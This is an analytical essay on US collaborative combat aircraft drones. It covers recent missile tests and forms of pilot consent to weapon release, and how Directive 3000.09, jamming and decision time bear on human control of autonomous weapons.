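An order to defend an area passes through all of these parts. The US Navy demonstrated such an order on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as practice targets. A virtual F/A-18 commanded them, and their two opponents were also simulated. Southern Maryland News Net reports that the F/A-18 directed the drones to defend designated combat air patrol locations, where fighters wait in the air to meet an attack.

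The pilot gives the order on a screen. In an F-22, the pilot might mark an area on a tablet, choose "defend" from a list of tasks and assign two drones to it. For the Navy demonstration, the company CTSI supplied the mission-planning software and the pilot interface. The software behind any such interface has to turn the pilot's choices into a message that a drone's computer can use, with coordinates, a task and any limits.

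The data link then carries the message to the drones. The drones were real aircraft in the air, but the fighter commanding them was not. A Navy official said this was the first time the Navy had flown an autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond its remote-control operator's visual range.

Once the message arrives, the mission software has to supply most of the detail, because "defend" gives no route, height or speed. A program carrying out such an order has to decide where each drone should wait, which one should meet an intruder, and how far it may go before leaving the area uncovered. When the simulated opponents moved towards the patrol locations, the BQM-177As responded "according to their mission tasking". Southern Maryland News Net does not describe the manoeuvres, so it is unknown how good those decisions were.

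To make a drone intercept something, mission software can send the flight software a heading, a height and a speed. The flight software then calculates the bank angle, elevator position and thrust needed to reach them. The Navy and Shield AI had tested the control laws for this, along with some basic behaviours, in August. The December flight also used parts of the Navy's version of A-GRA. As the aircraft turns, it sends its position and sensor reports back over the link so that the pilot can see what it is doing and change the order.

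Software thus made a series of decisions from one human instruction. In Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, an Air Force officer calls such instructions "intent-based commands", which let one person manage several aircraft while machines handle procedures.

The demonstration is good evidence that one order can set two real drones working on a shared task, but it provides little evidence that they can find and identify an enemy. The opponents were simulated, so a real radar could not detect them. The simulation had to provide their positions, and the drones never had to tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

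The order also doesn't specify what the drones may do to an intruder. "Defend" could mean following it, getting in its way, jamming its radar or shooting it down. After giving the order, the pilot might still have to approve any shot at a particular aircraft. But if the order itself permits the drones to fire at whatever enters the area, the software selects the targets and the drones are autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The pilot could start either mission with the same gesture on the same tablet, and only the permissions attached to it would differ.

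The October 2026 flight was more realistic in one way, because a real F-22 directed a real YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. But the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so the flight adds little to what outsiders know about how much was left to the drone's software.

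### Where a limit on firing could sit

The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, issued after an FQ-44 fired an inert missile in July 2026, says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release any weapon. Engineers could implement this rule in more than one part of the drone.

Designers could put the consent check in the mission software. Hivemind or Sidekick would work out a possible shot, propose it to the pilot, and issue the launch command only after receiving consent. This arrangement would fit FlightGlobal's description of the mission software. A fault in the program could then affect both the proposal and the consent check.

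They could instead place the check in the aircraft's weapon system, the equipment that prepares and releases a missile. The weapon system would then refuse any launch command that arrived without valid consent, whichever mission program sent it. Or they could put a check in both places, so that a launch command would have to pass two. Dangerous machinery commonly uses two checks, but they give less protection than they appear to if both rely on the same message from the same software.

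Before the Air Force's live firing, engineers checked the data link between the aircraft and its weapon system to make sure that the drone carried out an operator's commands precisely in simulation. This tested the path from a human command to the weapon system, but not whether the system would reject a launch command to which no human had consented. The Air Force could keep its promise with any of these designs, or even with one that relied mainly on operators following procedures, so an outsider cannot tell from the promise which one the CCA uses.

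The location of the check matters a good deal when somebody replaces the mission software, though it might make no difference to a pilot on an ordinary mission.

### Behaviour that can change after purchase

In a traditional programme, one main contractor controls every part of a weapon system, and changing the system's behaviour can require a long and costly upgrade by that contractor. A-GRA is meant to end this dependence. The Aviationist reports that the Air Force should be able to swap or upgrade mission software without extensive changes to the aircraft. An Air Force official said the approach lets the service "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet" fast enough to stay ahead of an enemy.

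Anduril, Collins and Shield AI hold contracts for the first of two six-month rounds, after which the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier of mission software by summer 2027. *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force may also license mission software at any time over six years from any of these three companies or from General Atomics, Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman. A drone delivered in 2028 might therefore fly in 2031 with software from a company that had no part in its original tests.

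Some software updates would be harmless, such as a more efficient way to patrol. Others would affect human control without an announced change of policy. An update could lower the confidence required before the software labels an aircraft hostile, change the order in which it lists targets, or require one approval per target instead of one per missile.

If the consent check is only in the mission software, every new mission program has to include a working version, and testers have to confirm that it does. The check applies to any new mission program if the weapon system enforces it. This is sturdier, because loosening the check would take a deliberate change to a second component. But the weapon system also runs on software, so an official with the right authority could still order that change.

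Quick software updates can also make drones safer. If a program misidentifies aircraft in an exercise, the Air Force could correct every drone in the fleet without waiting for a new production batch. It could add restrictions the same way, such as requiring the software to get approval again when a target changes course. A software fix helped the YFQ-42A return to flight in about six weeks.

Test results go out of date faster under this system, though, because flights with one version of the software are weak evidence of how the next will behave. The X-62A's frequently rewritten programs had the same problem. Testers can compare versions in simulation and repeat the most important flights, but each repeat takes up some of the time the system is meant to save.

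The payment terms also give companies a reason to heed pilots' views. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company supplies a combat capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback", according to its announcement, quoted in Trevithick (2026), *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. Pilots may well reward software that explains its proposals clearly, but they may also mark down software that interrupts them too often for approval. Which has more effect will depend on what the Air Force asks them to judge.

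Other parts of the system can change besides the mission program. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that Air Force officials describe the CCA as a weapon system that also includes mission planning, debriefing tools and training. If planners can set the boundaries of an area or the conditions for proposing a shot before each flight, two drones with identical software might behave quite differently on the same day.

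### Designs in other countries

Several other countries have loyal wingmen or similar jets. Some have flown for years, while others first appeared as models at air shows. A missile displayed under a model's wing does not prove that the aircraft can fire it.

| Country | Design | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat | First flew in February 2021 |
| Turkey | Baykar Kizilelma | First flew in December 2022 |
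| Russia | Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik | First flew in August 2019, and flew with a crewed Su-57 fighter that September |
| China | GJ-11 | Flown; official video in November 2025 showed it in the air with a crewed J-20 fighter |
| China | FH-97A | Displayed at the Zhuhai air show in 2022 |
| France and partners | nEUROn | First flew in December 2012, as a technology demonstrator |
| Germany | Airbus Wingman | Displayed as a full-size model in Berlin in 2024 |
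| Germany | Helsing CA-1 Europa | Displayed in September 2025, with a first flight then planned for 2027 |

The MQ-28, which Boeing developed with Australia, is the closest to the American drones in purpose. In July 2026 the US Air Force sent F-15EX fighters to Kadena Air Base in Japan, partly to test teaming with an MQ-28, according to the Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The Kizilelma is heavier, and Turkey also wants to operate it from a ship. Both aircraft had fired air-to-air missiles at target drones by the end of 2025.

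European air forces are pursuing their own designs and considering American ones. The Netherlands formalised a partnership with the US Air Force in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs, according to Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. Collins has a version of Sidekick that it could offer to foreign customers if the US government approved the export. A foreign buyer could then use the same aircraft or software as the United States under different rules.

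Public appearances reveal much less about who approves a shot. China's video of the GJ-11 beside a J-20 shows that the two can fly in formation, but a person on the ground, a pilot in the J-20 or software in the drone could have been directing the GJ-11. A more revealing case came in October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own Okhotnik drones over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it and Ukraine might otherwise have captured it intact.

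## How a weapon release is approved

Both American loyal wingmen have now fired a missile, the YFQ-44A in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November. Public accounts of the firings only partly describe what the human operator did and how much the software did before and after the operator's decision.

### The July 2026 shot

Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president of autonomous airpower, describes the YFQ-44A's live-fire test in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base, and Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track". An operator then tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The test probably took place on 10 July, five days before the U.S. Air Force announced it, because the identification number on the launch photograph in the service's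 *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* begins 260710.

The word "ingested" suggests that the track came from outside the drone, in which case the drone did not find or fix the target. Lattice handled the track, the operator took the "target" step by choosing to attack, and the drone carried out the launch. Shushnar did not describe any assessment of the result.

He called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". That phrase usually describes a radio link that reaches past the horizon through a satellite or a relay, so the operator may have been far from the drone. It could also refer to the distance to the target. The operator's location is not public. General Wilsbach, the Air Force Chief of Staff, declined to give more details, citing operational security.

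It is also not public whether Lattice proposed the shot or the operator ordered it unprompted. The time between approval and launch is unknown too, and it affects how much the software decided. An instruction to engage could mean "fire now" or "get into a good position and fire when ready". In the second case, the software chooses when to fire, which may be some minutes after the operator's approval.

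At a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of the Air Force's Air Combat Command said that software can help identify threats and recommend engagements, but that operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release. Major Trent McMullen, who tests autonomy software on XQ-58 drones at Eglin Air Force Base, said that his teams make the software request permission before every simulated shot, even if it learned to fight by trial and error.

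Anduril made both the aircraft and the mission software in the July test, so the shot doesn't show how Hivemind or Sidekick would handle an operator's consent. In February, according to Aerospace America, a Fury flew a set of test tasks under Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's software in the same flight and repeated them. The designers of a drone that can switch programs in flight need a rule for whether consent given under the old program still holds under the new one.

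### Live motor, inert warhead

Reports disagree about whether the July missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson called it an "inert AIM-120", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. Breaking Defense called it a live munition. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) also judged it live because the photograph shows a yellow band, which marks an explosive warhead, and a brown band, which marks the rocket motor.

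Much of the disagreement disappears if "live" and "inert" refer to different parts of the missile. The motor must have worked, since the missile flew away from the drone. Wilsbach said that it "was tracking the target", so its guidance seems to have worked too. The missiles the YFQ-44A carried in February were Captive Air Training Missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. Those stay attached to the aircraft, so this missile was a different kind. A live-fire test needs a real launch but not an explosive warhead, which test teams often replace with instruments.

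The missile most likely had a live motor but no live warhead. The yellow band is evidence against this, but The Aviationist said only that the missile "appears" to be live, and the image was too poor to show which variant it was. The spokesperson, by contrast, was speaking for the service that ran the test. The type of warhead does not affect the question of human control, because the operator's decision would have been the same either way.

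### A target made of data

The Air Force said the drone fired at a "digital target", so there was no real aircraft for the missile to hit. The target's position and speed would have come from a simulation instead of a radar track.

This makes Wilsbach's remark about tracking harder to interpret. An AIM-120 normally flies the first part of its flight using position updates sent to it, then switches on its own radar near the target. It could follow updates about a simulated aircraft, but its radar would get no reflection from one. Wilsbach was probably describing the first part of the flight, unless the engineers also fed simulated returns to the missile's radar.

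The test is good evidence that the missile can leave the drone safely and that an operator's command can launch it. It also gave engineers measurements to compare with their models. The Air Force SEEK EAGLE Office runs a separate approval process for safe separation and decides which weapons an aircraft may carry. Its director, Colonel Alec Spencer, told the same conference that when the need is urgent, he wants engineers to accept "an 80% solution" instead of holding out for 99.9 per cent, and to describe the remaining risk so that he can accept it. His approval covers the fit between missile and aircraft, not what the missile is fired at.

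The July test, like the Navy's demonstration against simulated opponents, shows almost nothing about target identification. The operator could not have approved the wrong target unless the engineers planted a false one.

The Air Force's F-15EX fighter did more in its first missile shot than the YFQ-44A did in the July test. King reports in *Eagle II fires first missile during live-fire event* that in January 2022 the jet detected a real target drone with its own sensors, tracked it accurately enough for a missile shot, and fired. Testers ended the missile's flight once they had judged the shot a success. The comparison is a little unfair to the YFQ-44A, since a wingman may often fire on a track from another aircraft. But the pilot who approves such a shot relies on an identification made elsewhere, and the July test did not examine how reliable that identification would be.

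General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said these tests provide "operational validation". The announcement quoting him also calls them developmental testing, which is more accurate.

### The November shot and two foreign ones

The YFQ-42A also fired its first missile, an AIM-120, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in November 2026, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The test took place at the Navy's China Lake range, according to General Atomics' *'Vengeance' First CCA to Fire Munitions from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the American, Australian and Turkish drones that had fired before it could not launch from an internal bay.

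Less is public about the person's part in the November shot than in July's, for which a company executive described an operator giving a particular instruction. Before the November firing, the Air Force used flights with inert missiles to check that the drone carried out operators' commands precisely, which implies that an operator commanded the launch. But neither the company's announcement nor Rogoway's account identifies who or what detected the target, tracked it or approved the attack, so the claim that a person decided depends on the Air Force's general rule. Airforce Technology reported that both drones were due to fly with the Air Force's existing aircraft in a December exercise called Emerald Flag.

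Australia and Turkey had already fired at real targets. On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone, with an AIM-120, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. The Royal Australian Air Force led the test with American support. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) reports that the test used crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. Earlier that month a Kizilelma launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one at a physical target drone, according to Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026).

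The foreign tests went further than the American ones because they gave the missile's radar a real target to detect and left wreckage, which is much better proof of a hit than a simulated result. They are no better as evidence about identification, because the people running a missile range know which aircraft is the target before takeoff. A hit also can't show who approved the shot, since the missile would follow the same path whether a pilot or software alone had chosen the target.

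### Two statements about the same test

In its July announcement, the US Air Force promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". The same announcement quotes General White as saying that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements seem to contradict each other.

Both can be true if "employ" means deciding to use a weapon and "execute the sequence" means carrying that decision out. A pilot would decide that the drone may shoot down a particular aircraft, and the drone would then close the distance, choose the moment and launch the weapon. Shushnar's account of July fits this reading, since the operator chose the target and the drone did the rest.

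White's phrase would also fit a much looser arrangement, because it puts no limit on what the parameters may be. A pilot could define them as one aircraft on the screen, or as a block of airspace, a type of target and a period of time, leaving the software to find targets that match. The drone would be operating within pilot-defined parameters in both cases, but a person would have selected the target only in the first.

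The Air Force's promise sounds stricter. It reserves "the decision to release any weapon system" for a human operator, which most naturally means that a person decides about each weapon. But it does not specify when the operator must decide, so an official could argue that a pilot who authorized attacks in a block of airspace had already decided on every launch that followed. The Air Force also promises that the operator will be in command of the drone "at all times", which is hard to guarantee when an enemy can jam the link.

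It is also unclear how much a pilot would do to define the parameters. If planners load the limits before take-off and the pilot accepts them with one tap, they are formally his, though he may not have thought about each one.

White's sentence is best read as a description of what the drone can do, and the promise as a statement of what policy allows. Shushnar and Borger both describe a practice narrower than White's words would permit, and their accounts are better evidence of how the Air Force uses the drones today. White's sentence is a better guide to what the drones could do if the policy changed.

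### Four forms of consent

An invented example, which does not describe the settings of any real drone, shows how much the parameters matter. Suppose one pilot has four drones defending a patrol area. The YFQ-44A carries weapons on two attachment points under its wings, so assume each drone has two missiles, for a total of eight. The pilot could consent in any of four ways.

| What the pilot approves | What the pilot knows when approving | What the software decides afterwards | Directive category that seems to apply |
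|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | Which drone will fire at which aircraft, and the current evidence that the aircraft is hostile | How to fly the drone and guide the missile | Semi-autonomous |
| Each named target | Which aircraft to attack, and the evidence against it at that moment | Which drone fires, when, and whether to fire again after a miss | Semi-autonomous |
| A specific group of aircraft | That these aircraft are flying together and appear hostile | The order of attack, and whether an aircraft still belongs to the group | Semi-autonomous, as long as the group stays distinct |
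| Any hostile aircraft in the area for ten minutes | The boundaries, the traffic expected there, and the test the software uses for "hostile" | Which aircraft are hostile and which of them to attack | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the pilot can stop an attack |

Suppose four enemy fighters approach together, the drones fire one missile at each, and one missile misses. If the pilot approves each shot, he makes five decisions, and before the fifth he can check the surviving fighter again, which may have turned back. If he approves each target, he makes four decisions, and the software fires the extra missile without further approval. If he approves the group, he makes one decision.

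When the pilot consents to attacks within an area, he also decides only once, but he may do so before any of the fighters has appeared. An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour covers 90 miles in nine minutes, so one that the drones attack nine minutes after he consents could have been 90 miles away when he did. The drones could attack it without him or anyone else having looked at it.

If a fifth aircraft arrives after six minutes, the drones must ask before attacking it under any of the narrower consents. Under the area consent, they attack it without asking if the software labels it hostile, unless the pilot notices and stops them in time.

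A mistake by the pilot also has larger consequences when his consent covers more. If he wrongly approves one shot, the drones fire one missile. If he wrongly approves the group, they may attack four aircraft. If he opens the area when a friendly formation is about to cross it, they may fire all eight missiles.

Older weapons already rely on a person approving a specific target. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link. Operators flew the drone most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, so the approval was rarely more than moments old. Four jets spread over a large area could act on an approval given much earlier.

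A single tablet could offer all four choices, which complicates the last column of the table because Directive 3000.09 classifies weapon systems rather than individual missions. If the Air Force added the area option to the menu, the drone would gain an autonomous mode and might lose its exemption from senior review, even if most pilots still approved every shot.

### When a group stops being a group

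Group consent is the hardest of these to classify, because the Pentagon has not explained how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's examples each describe a "particular" flight, formation or flotilla.

Approving a group of targets works well when the targets stay where they are, because none will leave the group while a drone is on its way. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike bombers parked at airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost the radio signal, it could continue, using onboard vision to identify and rank targets.

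In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters after reconnaissance spots it. At 20 miles per hour, each tank could travel almost 7 miles in 20 minutes, so the drones would have to search up to 140 square miles. That area might also contain tanks from other units, which the commander never saw.

The software then has to decide which tanks belong to the original group. If a sensor has followed each one without a break since the commander approved the attack, the drones are still attacking things that a person selected. If the sensor lost them, the software has to go by location and appearance. The target is then "any tank within seven miles", which is a category and an area rather than a group that someone picked out, much like the ten-minute consent in the air example.

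Just Security says that a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stayed inside the commander's assigned area. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible for an unlawful attack that followed. The argument is persuasive if the drones lost the tanks and found some again, but weaker if they kept every tank in view, because the tanks' scattering does not by itself change which vehicles the commander chose.

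The same problem arises much sooner with aircraft. At 600 miles per hour, four fighters that break formation can each cover those 7 miles in about 40 seconds, and fighters often split up when they detect a threat. They may also pass close to other aircraft. When that happens, a radar can confuse the two aircraft, and the software may attach the wrong label to each afterwards. If one was in the approved group and the other was a friendly jet, the consent would pass to the friendly jet without anyone deciding that it should.

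Designers could make the pilot's consent lapse for any aircraft the software loses track of. This would keep the software's targets tied to the pilot's selection, but the pilot would get new requests for consent when the fight was busiest. Designers could instead let consent continue if the software finds an aircraft and its confidence score for a match with the original is above a set threshold. The pilot's selection would then depend on that threshold, which a software update could lower.

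### A wider consent under the same words

An approval has several limits that someone could relax one at a time, including how many aircraft it covers, how many missiles it permits and how long it lasts. Suppose an air force requires a pilot to approve each shot, and each approval expires after 30 seconds. Pilots complain that they have to approve a second missile whenever the first one misses, so the air force lets one approval cover as many missiles as it takes to destroy the target. Targets keep slipping out of range, so it extends the time limit to five minutes. Later it lets one approval cover a whole flight of aircraft.

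Each of these changes has a sensible reason, and none needs a new aircraft. Together, they might leave a pilot who once judged every launch making one decision for four aircraft, five minutes before the last missile is fired. A spokesperson could still truthfully say that the drones never fire without a person's approval.

On a strict definition, the drones have a human in the loop until the air force adopts area consent. Even a pilot who approves an attack on a flight of four has approved attacks on those four aircraft. Under area consent, the pilot opens an area for ten minutes without approving any particular attack. He is then on the loop if he can still intervene, and out of the loop otherwise.

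Loose use of the term "human in the loop" can hide even that last step. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine describes today's human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". A pilot who starts a ten-minute consent has initiated an action, so under that wording an official could call the arrangement "human in the loop".

Wider consent does not always mean worse judgement. A pilot who has watched a formation for five minutes on good sensors may understand it better than one who has to answer eight separate requests in a minute. Commanders also give human pilots permission to attack any hostile aircraft in an area. Few people would say this takes humans out of the decision, and the pilot still looks at each aircraft before firing. If a drone receives the same permission, the commander may be the last person to make a decision about the attack.

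Investigators would struggle to tell from a record of approvals alone how far a consent had widened. If an air force logged only that a person had approved something before each launch, eight launches under one ten-minute consent would look the same as eight launches that a pilot had judged separately. McMullen argued at the conference that people should be able to question the software after a mission, as instructors question pilots in a debrief. To judge the human's part as well, investigators would need to know what the pilot saw, when he gave his approval and how many launches followed.

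## Jamming, speed and the case for delegating the shot

Supporters of delegation argue that a pilot's consent may not always reach the drone in time, because an enemy can jam the radio link and a fight between jets may end before a person can answer. A drone that waits for permission could then lose to one that doesn't. Both arguments are serious, but they support approving targets earlier more strongly than letting the drone choose them.

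### How a link fails

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver is using, so that the receiver can't pick out the message. Whether this works depends on how strong the noise and the message are when they arrive, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 100 km from the fighter directing it and 25 km from an enemy jammer with the same power and a similar antenna, the jammer's signal arrives 16 times stronger, because the jammer is a quarter of the distance away.

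Engineers can partly counter jamming. An antenna can point at the fighter and pick up little from other directions, the radio can hop between frequencies, and other aircraft can relay messages. But a wingman often flies well ahead of the fighter, farther from its own side's transmitter and closer to the enemy's jammers.

Jamming can also cut a link in only one direction. A jammer close to the drone may stop it from receiving commands while the fighter still receives its reports. A pilot who was only on the loop could then watch the drone line up on the wrong aircraft and be unable to stop it.

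Links also fail without enemy interference. A banking aircraft can block its own antenna, and equipment breaks. Pilots sometimes stop transmitting on purpose, because transmitting can reveal their position. The drone may be unable to tell these cases apart, so designers have to decide how many seconds of silence count as a lost link.

### What the drone does next

Once the drone treats the link as lost, it follows a rule somebody chose beforehand. It might return home, which is cautious but would let an enemy clear a patrol area with just a transmitter. It might circle at an agreed point, which uses fuel and makes its position easier to predict. It could carry on with its weapons locked, since it can still scout or draw an enemy's fire. Or it could continue and attack only what a person had already approved.

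None of these rules lets the drone pick a new target. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues for going further. It says autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that the emphasis should be on the human decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. Approval given before take-off suits a strike on a runway better than air combat.

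A lost-link rule can be more detailed than a single default. Articles from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, call for machines to carry encoded boundaries, limits on what they may recognise as a target, rules for aborting, and conditions for continuing, waiting, rerouting or engaging. One of them also raises the problem of how much evidence a system should need to regain a permission that it correctly lost when its evidence got worse. An enemy can manipulate how the system regains the permission as well as how it loses it.

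Suppose the jamming stops for five seconds. If the pilot's earlier consent becomes valid again, the drone may attack an aircraft that the pilot has since recognised as friendly. If the drone must request consent again after each interruption, short bursts of jamming might stop it from ever firing. Requiring new consent is safer, but the drone will lose some chances to fire.

### The directive's missing sentence

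From 2012 until 2023, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could finish an attack that a person had approved before the link failed, but it could not look for a new target. However, three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the rule.

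The January 2023 version omits that sentence. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the changes he considered most significant and did not mention this one. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the removal of a related reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had dropped the word "control" for technical accuracy. The new text still requires protection against unauthorised interference.

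The definitions preserve most of the old rule. Under the Department of Defense's current text, a drone that could be set to choose targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review. Regional commanders may not add such a mode on their own authority. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must also end it or get more input from an operator, and a drone that has lost its link can only end it.

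The new text is weaker in one respect, because the 2012 sentence set a design requirement, while the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend. If a software fault made a drone fire at an unselected target after it lost contact, the drone could still count as semi-autonomous because its makers did not intend the shot, which would be classed as a failure. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Under its terms, the risk of unintended engagements should be reduced to "acceptable levels", which does not mean taking the least possible risk by "never engaging targets".

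A drone designed to find and attack targets by itself after losing its link therefore still needs approval from the Pentagon's top officials. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction that a drone must not select new targets once it loses its link. The Pentagon could restore that instruction in the review that the president ordered in June 2026. This would not constrain the Air Force's loyal wingmen much, since the service already promises that a person will decide every weapon release.

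### What Ukraine and Russia have done

In Ukraine, where jamming is routine, a small attack drone often loses its signal near the end of its flight, when it drops behind trees or buildings or comes close to a jammer that protects the target. Armies cover this gap with terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the video and software keeps the drone pointed at it. If the signal fails 500 metres out and the drone is flying at 100 km/h, the software steers it for the last 18 seconds. A person has still chosen the target and seen it shortly before impact.

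Operation Spiderweb was a much deeper raid that relied more on software, and its quadcopters could also detonate on impact without a command, according to Just Security. Operators had selected the target groups, so the raid is good evidence that drones can cope with a lost signal without choosing their own targets, at least against parked bombers.

Russia's V2U goes further if, as Ukrainian intelligence believes, it can choose its own targets. That account comes from one side in the war, and it doesn't establish what Russian crews told the drone to do on any given flight. If they loaded the position and image of a particular building, a person selected the target, and the attack would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. If they loaded pictures of trucks and an area to search, the software selected the target. Both flights could look the same from the ground, and investigators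 might be unable to tell which had happened unless they recovered the mission data from the wreckage. The V2U is reasonable evidence that jamming has pushed at least one army towards autonomous attack, though it shows little about how well such attacks work.

Small drones are also an imperfect guide to loyal wingmen. Many need a person to steer them by video until the last moments, so jamming ruins the attack. A wingman flies itself and needs the link mainly for orders and consent to fire. It also carries several missiles and flies near friendly jets, so a wrong choice could do far more harm than a small drone hitting the wrong truck.

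### How long a person has

The case from speed has official support in the revised targeting doctrine that NDTV described. Some arithmetic shows where pace is a real obstacle.

At high altitude, where sound travels at about 295 metres per second, two aircraft flying head-on at Mach 0.9 approach each other at about 530 metres per second. They close a 50 km gap in 94 seconds and a 10 km gap in 19.

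For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on avoiding mid-air collisions allows a pilot about 10.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise it, realise that the two are on a collision course, decide which way to turn and move the controls. This is only a rough guide to how long approving a shot would take. The software has already found the aircraft, which saves time, but judging whether it is hostile may take longer than deciding which way to turn.

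The link adds little delay. A radio message crosses 100 km in a third of a millisecond. Through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, a request and its answer take roughly half a second, plus whatever the equipment adds. If the link takes two seconds in total, approval takes 12.5 seconds, during which the aircraft come 6.6 km closer together. The last two columns of the table below assume a missile that averages Mach 3 and a drone flying towards it at Mach 0.9.

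| Distance | Time until two aircraft meet | Left after a 12.5-second approval | Time until the missile arrives | Left after a 12.5-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 94 s | 82 s | 43 s | 31 s |
| 20 km | 38 s | 25 s | 17 s | 5 s |
| 10 km | 19 s | 6 s | 9 s | None |
| 5 km | 9 s | None | 4 s | None |

These times are upper limits for a useful decision, since the drone's own missile also has to reach its target, and an enemy who fires first has an advantage. Still, at 50 km a person has time to look, decide and perhaps ask a question, and a pilot who starts at 100 km has about three minutes. Most of the delay is human, so software that presents its evidence early and clearly would save much more time than a faster radio.

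### Long range, close range and incoming missiles

DARPA's next goal is combat beyond visual range, at distances where human approval is easiest to keep. Its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme will evaluate several AI programs in live flights on the VENOM F-16s, according to *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026).

At long range, much of the software's work is deciding where each aircraft should be, which sensors it should use and when a missile would be most likely to hit. A person can approve targets while it does this. The difficulty is identifying a possible target that nobody can see, so the pilot has to rely on radar, radio emissions and reports from other aircraft. The extra minute helps only if the pilot can use it to get better evidence.

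The VENOM flights can't show whether consent would survive jamming, because the pilot aboard doesn't need a radio link to the aircraft.

A dogfight leaves much less time. In the X-62A trials, two jets would have closed the last 2,000 feet between them in about a second, and a chance to shoot may be just as short. A person can't approve each shot at that pace, but could approve the target at 50 km and let the software time the shots at 5 km. That approval would stay tied to one aircraft as long as the drone kept track of it, which is difficult when jets cross paths. Speed is a good reason to approve a specific target in advance, but a weaker reason to let the drone attack any other aircraft that arrives.

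An incoming missile is the hardest case for requiring human approval to use a weapon, but most of the quick responses don't involve a weapon, so they don't need that approval. The drone can turn away, release decoys or jam the missile's radar without attacking anyone. Shooting the missile down does involve a weapon, but armed forces have let machines do that for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets in defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

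Firing at the aircraft that launched the missile is different because it may have a pilot on board. Even so, the 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, a category in which Scharre includes aircraft. He points out that this exemption, unlike the one for defending crewed ships and bases, is not limited to local defence against sudden or massed attacks. A drone that shot back at a crewed fighter might therefore qualify, provided that an operator could intervene, which would not be possible if the enemy jammed the link.

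Saving a drone is also less important than saving a crewed aircraft. A pilot under attack may have to fire to survive, but an uncrewed aircraft can hold its fire and be lost without anyone dying. This is a strong argument for restraint in a small clash. In a large war, though, holding fire could lead to the deaths of crews the drones were supposed to protect.

### Friendly fire and escalation

A drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails does so when it has the least information. The jamming that blocks a pilot's consent may also block reports of where friendly aircraft are. If a friendly formation changed its route while the link was down, the drone might find jets it could not account for where it expected enemies. An enemy could also switch the drone into its autonomous mode by turning on a jammer.

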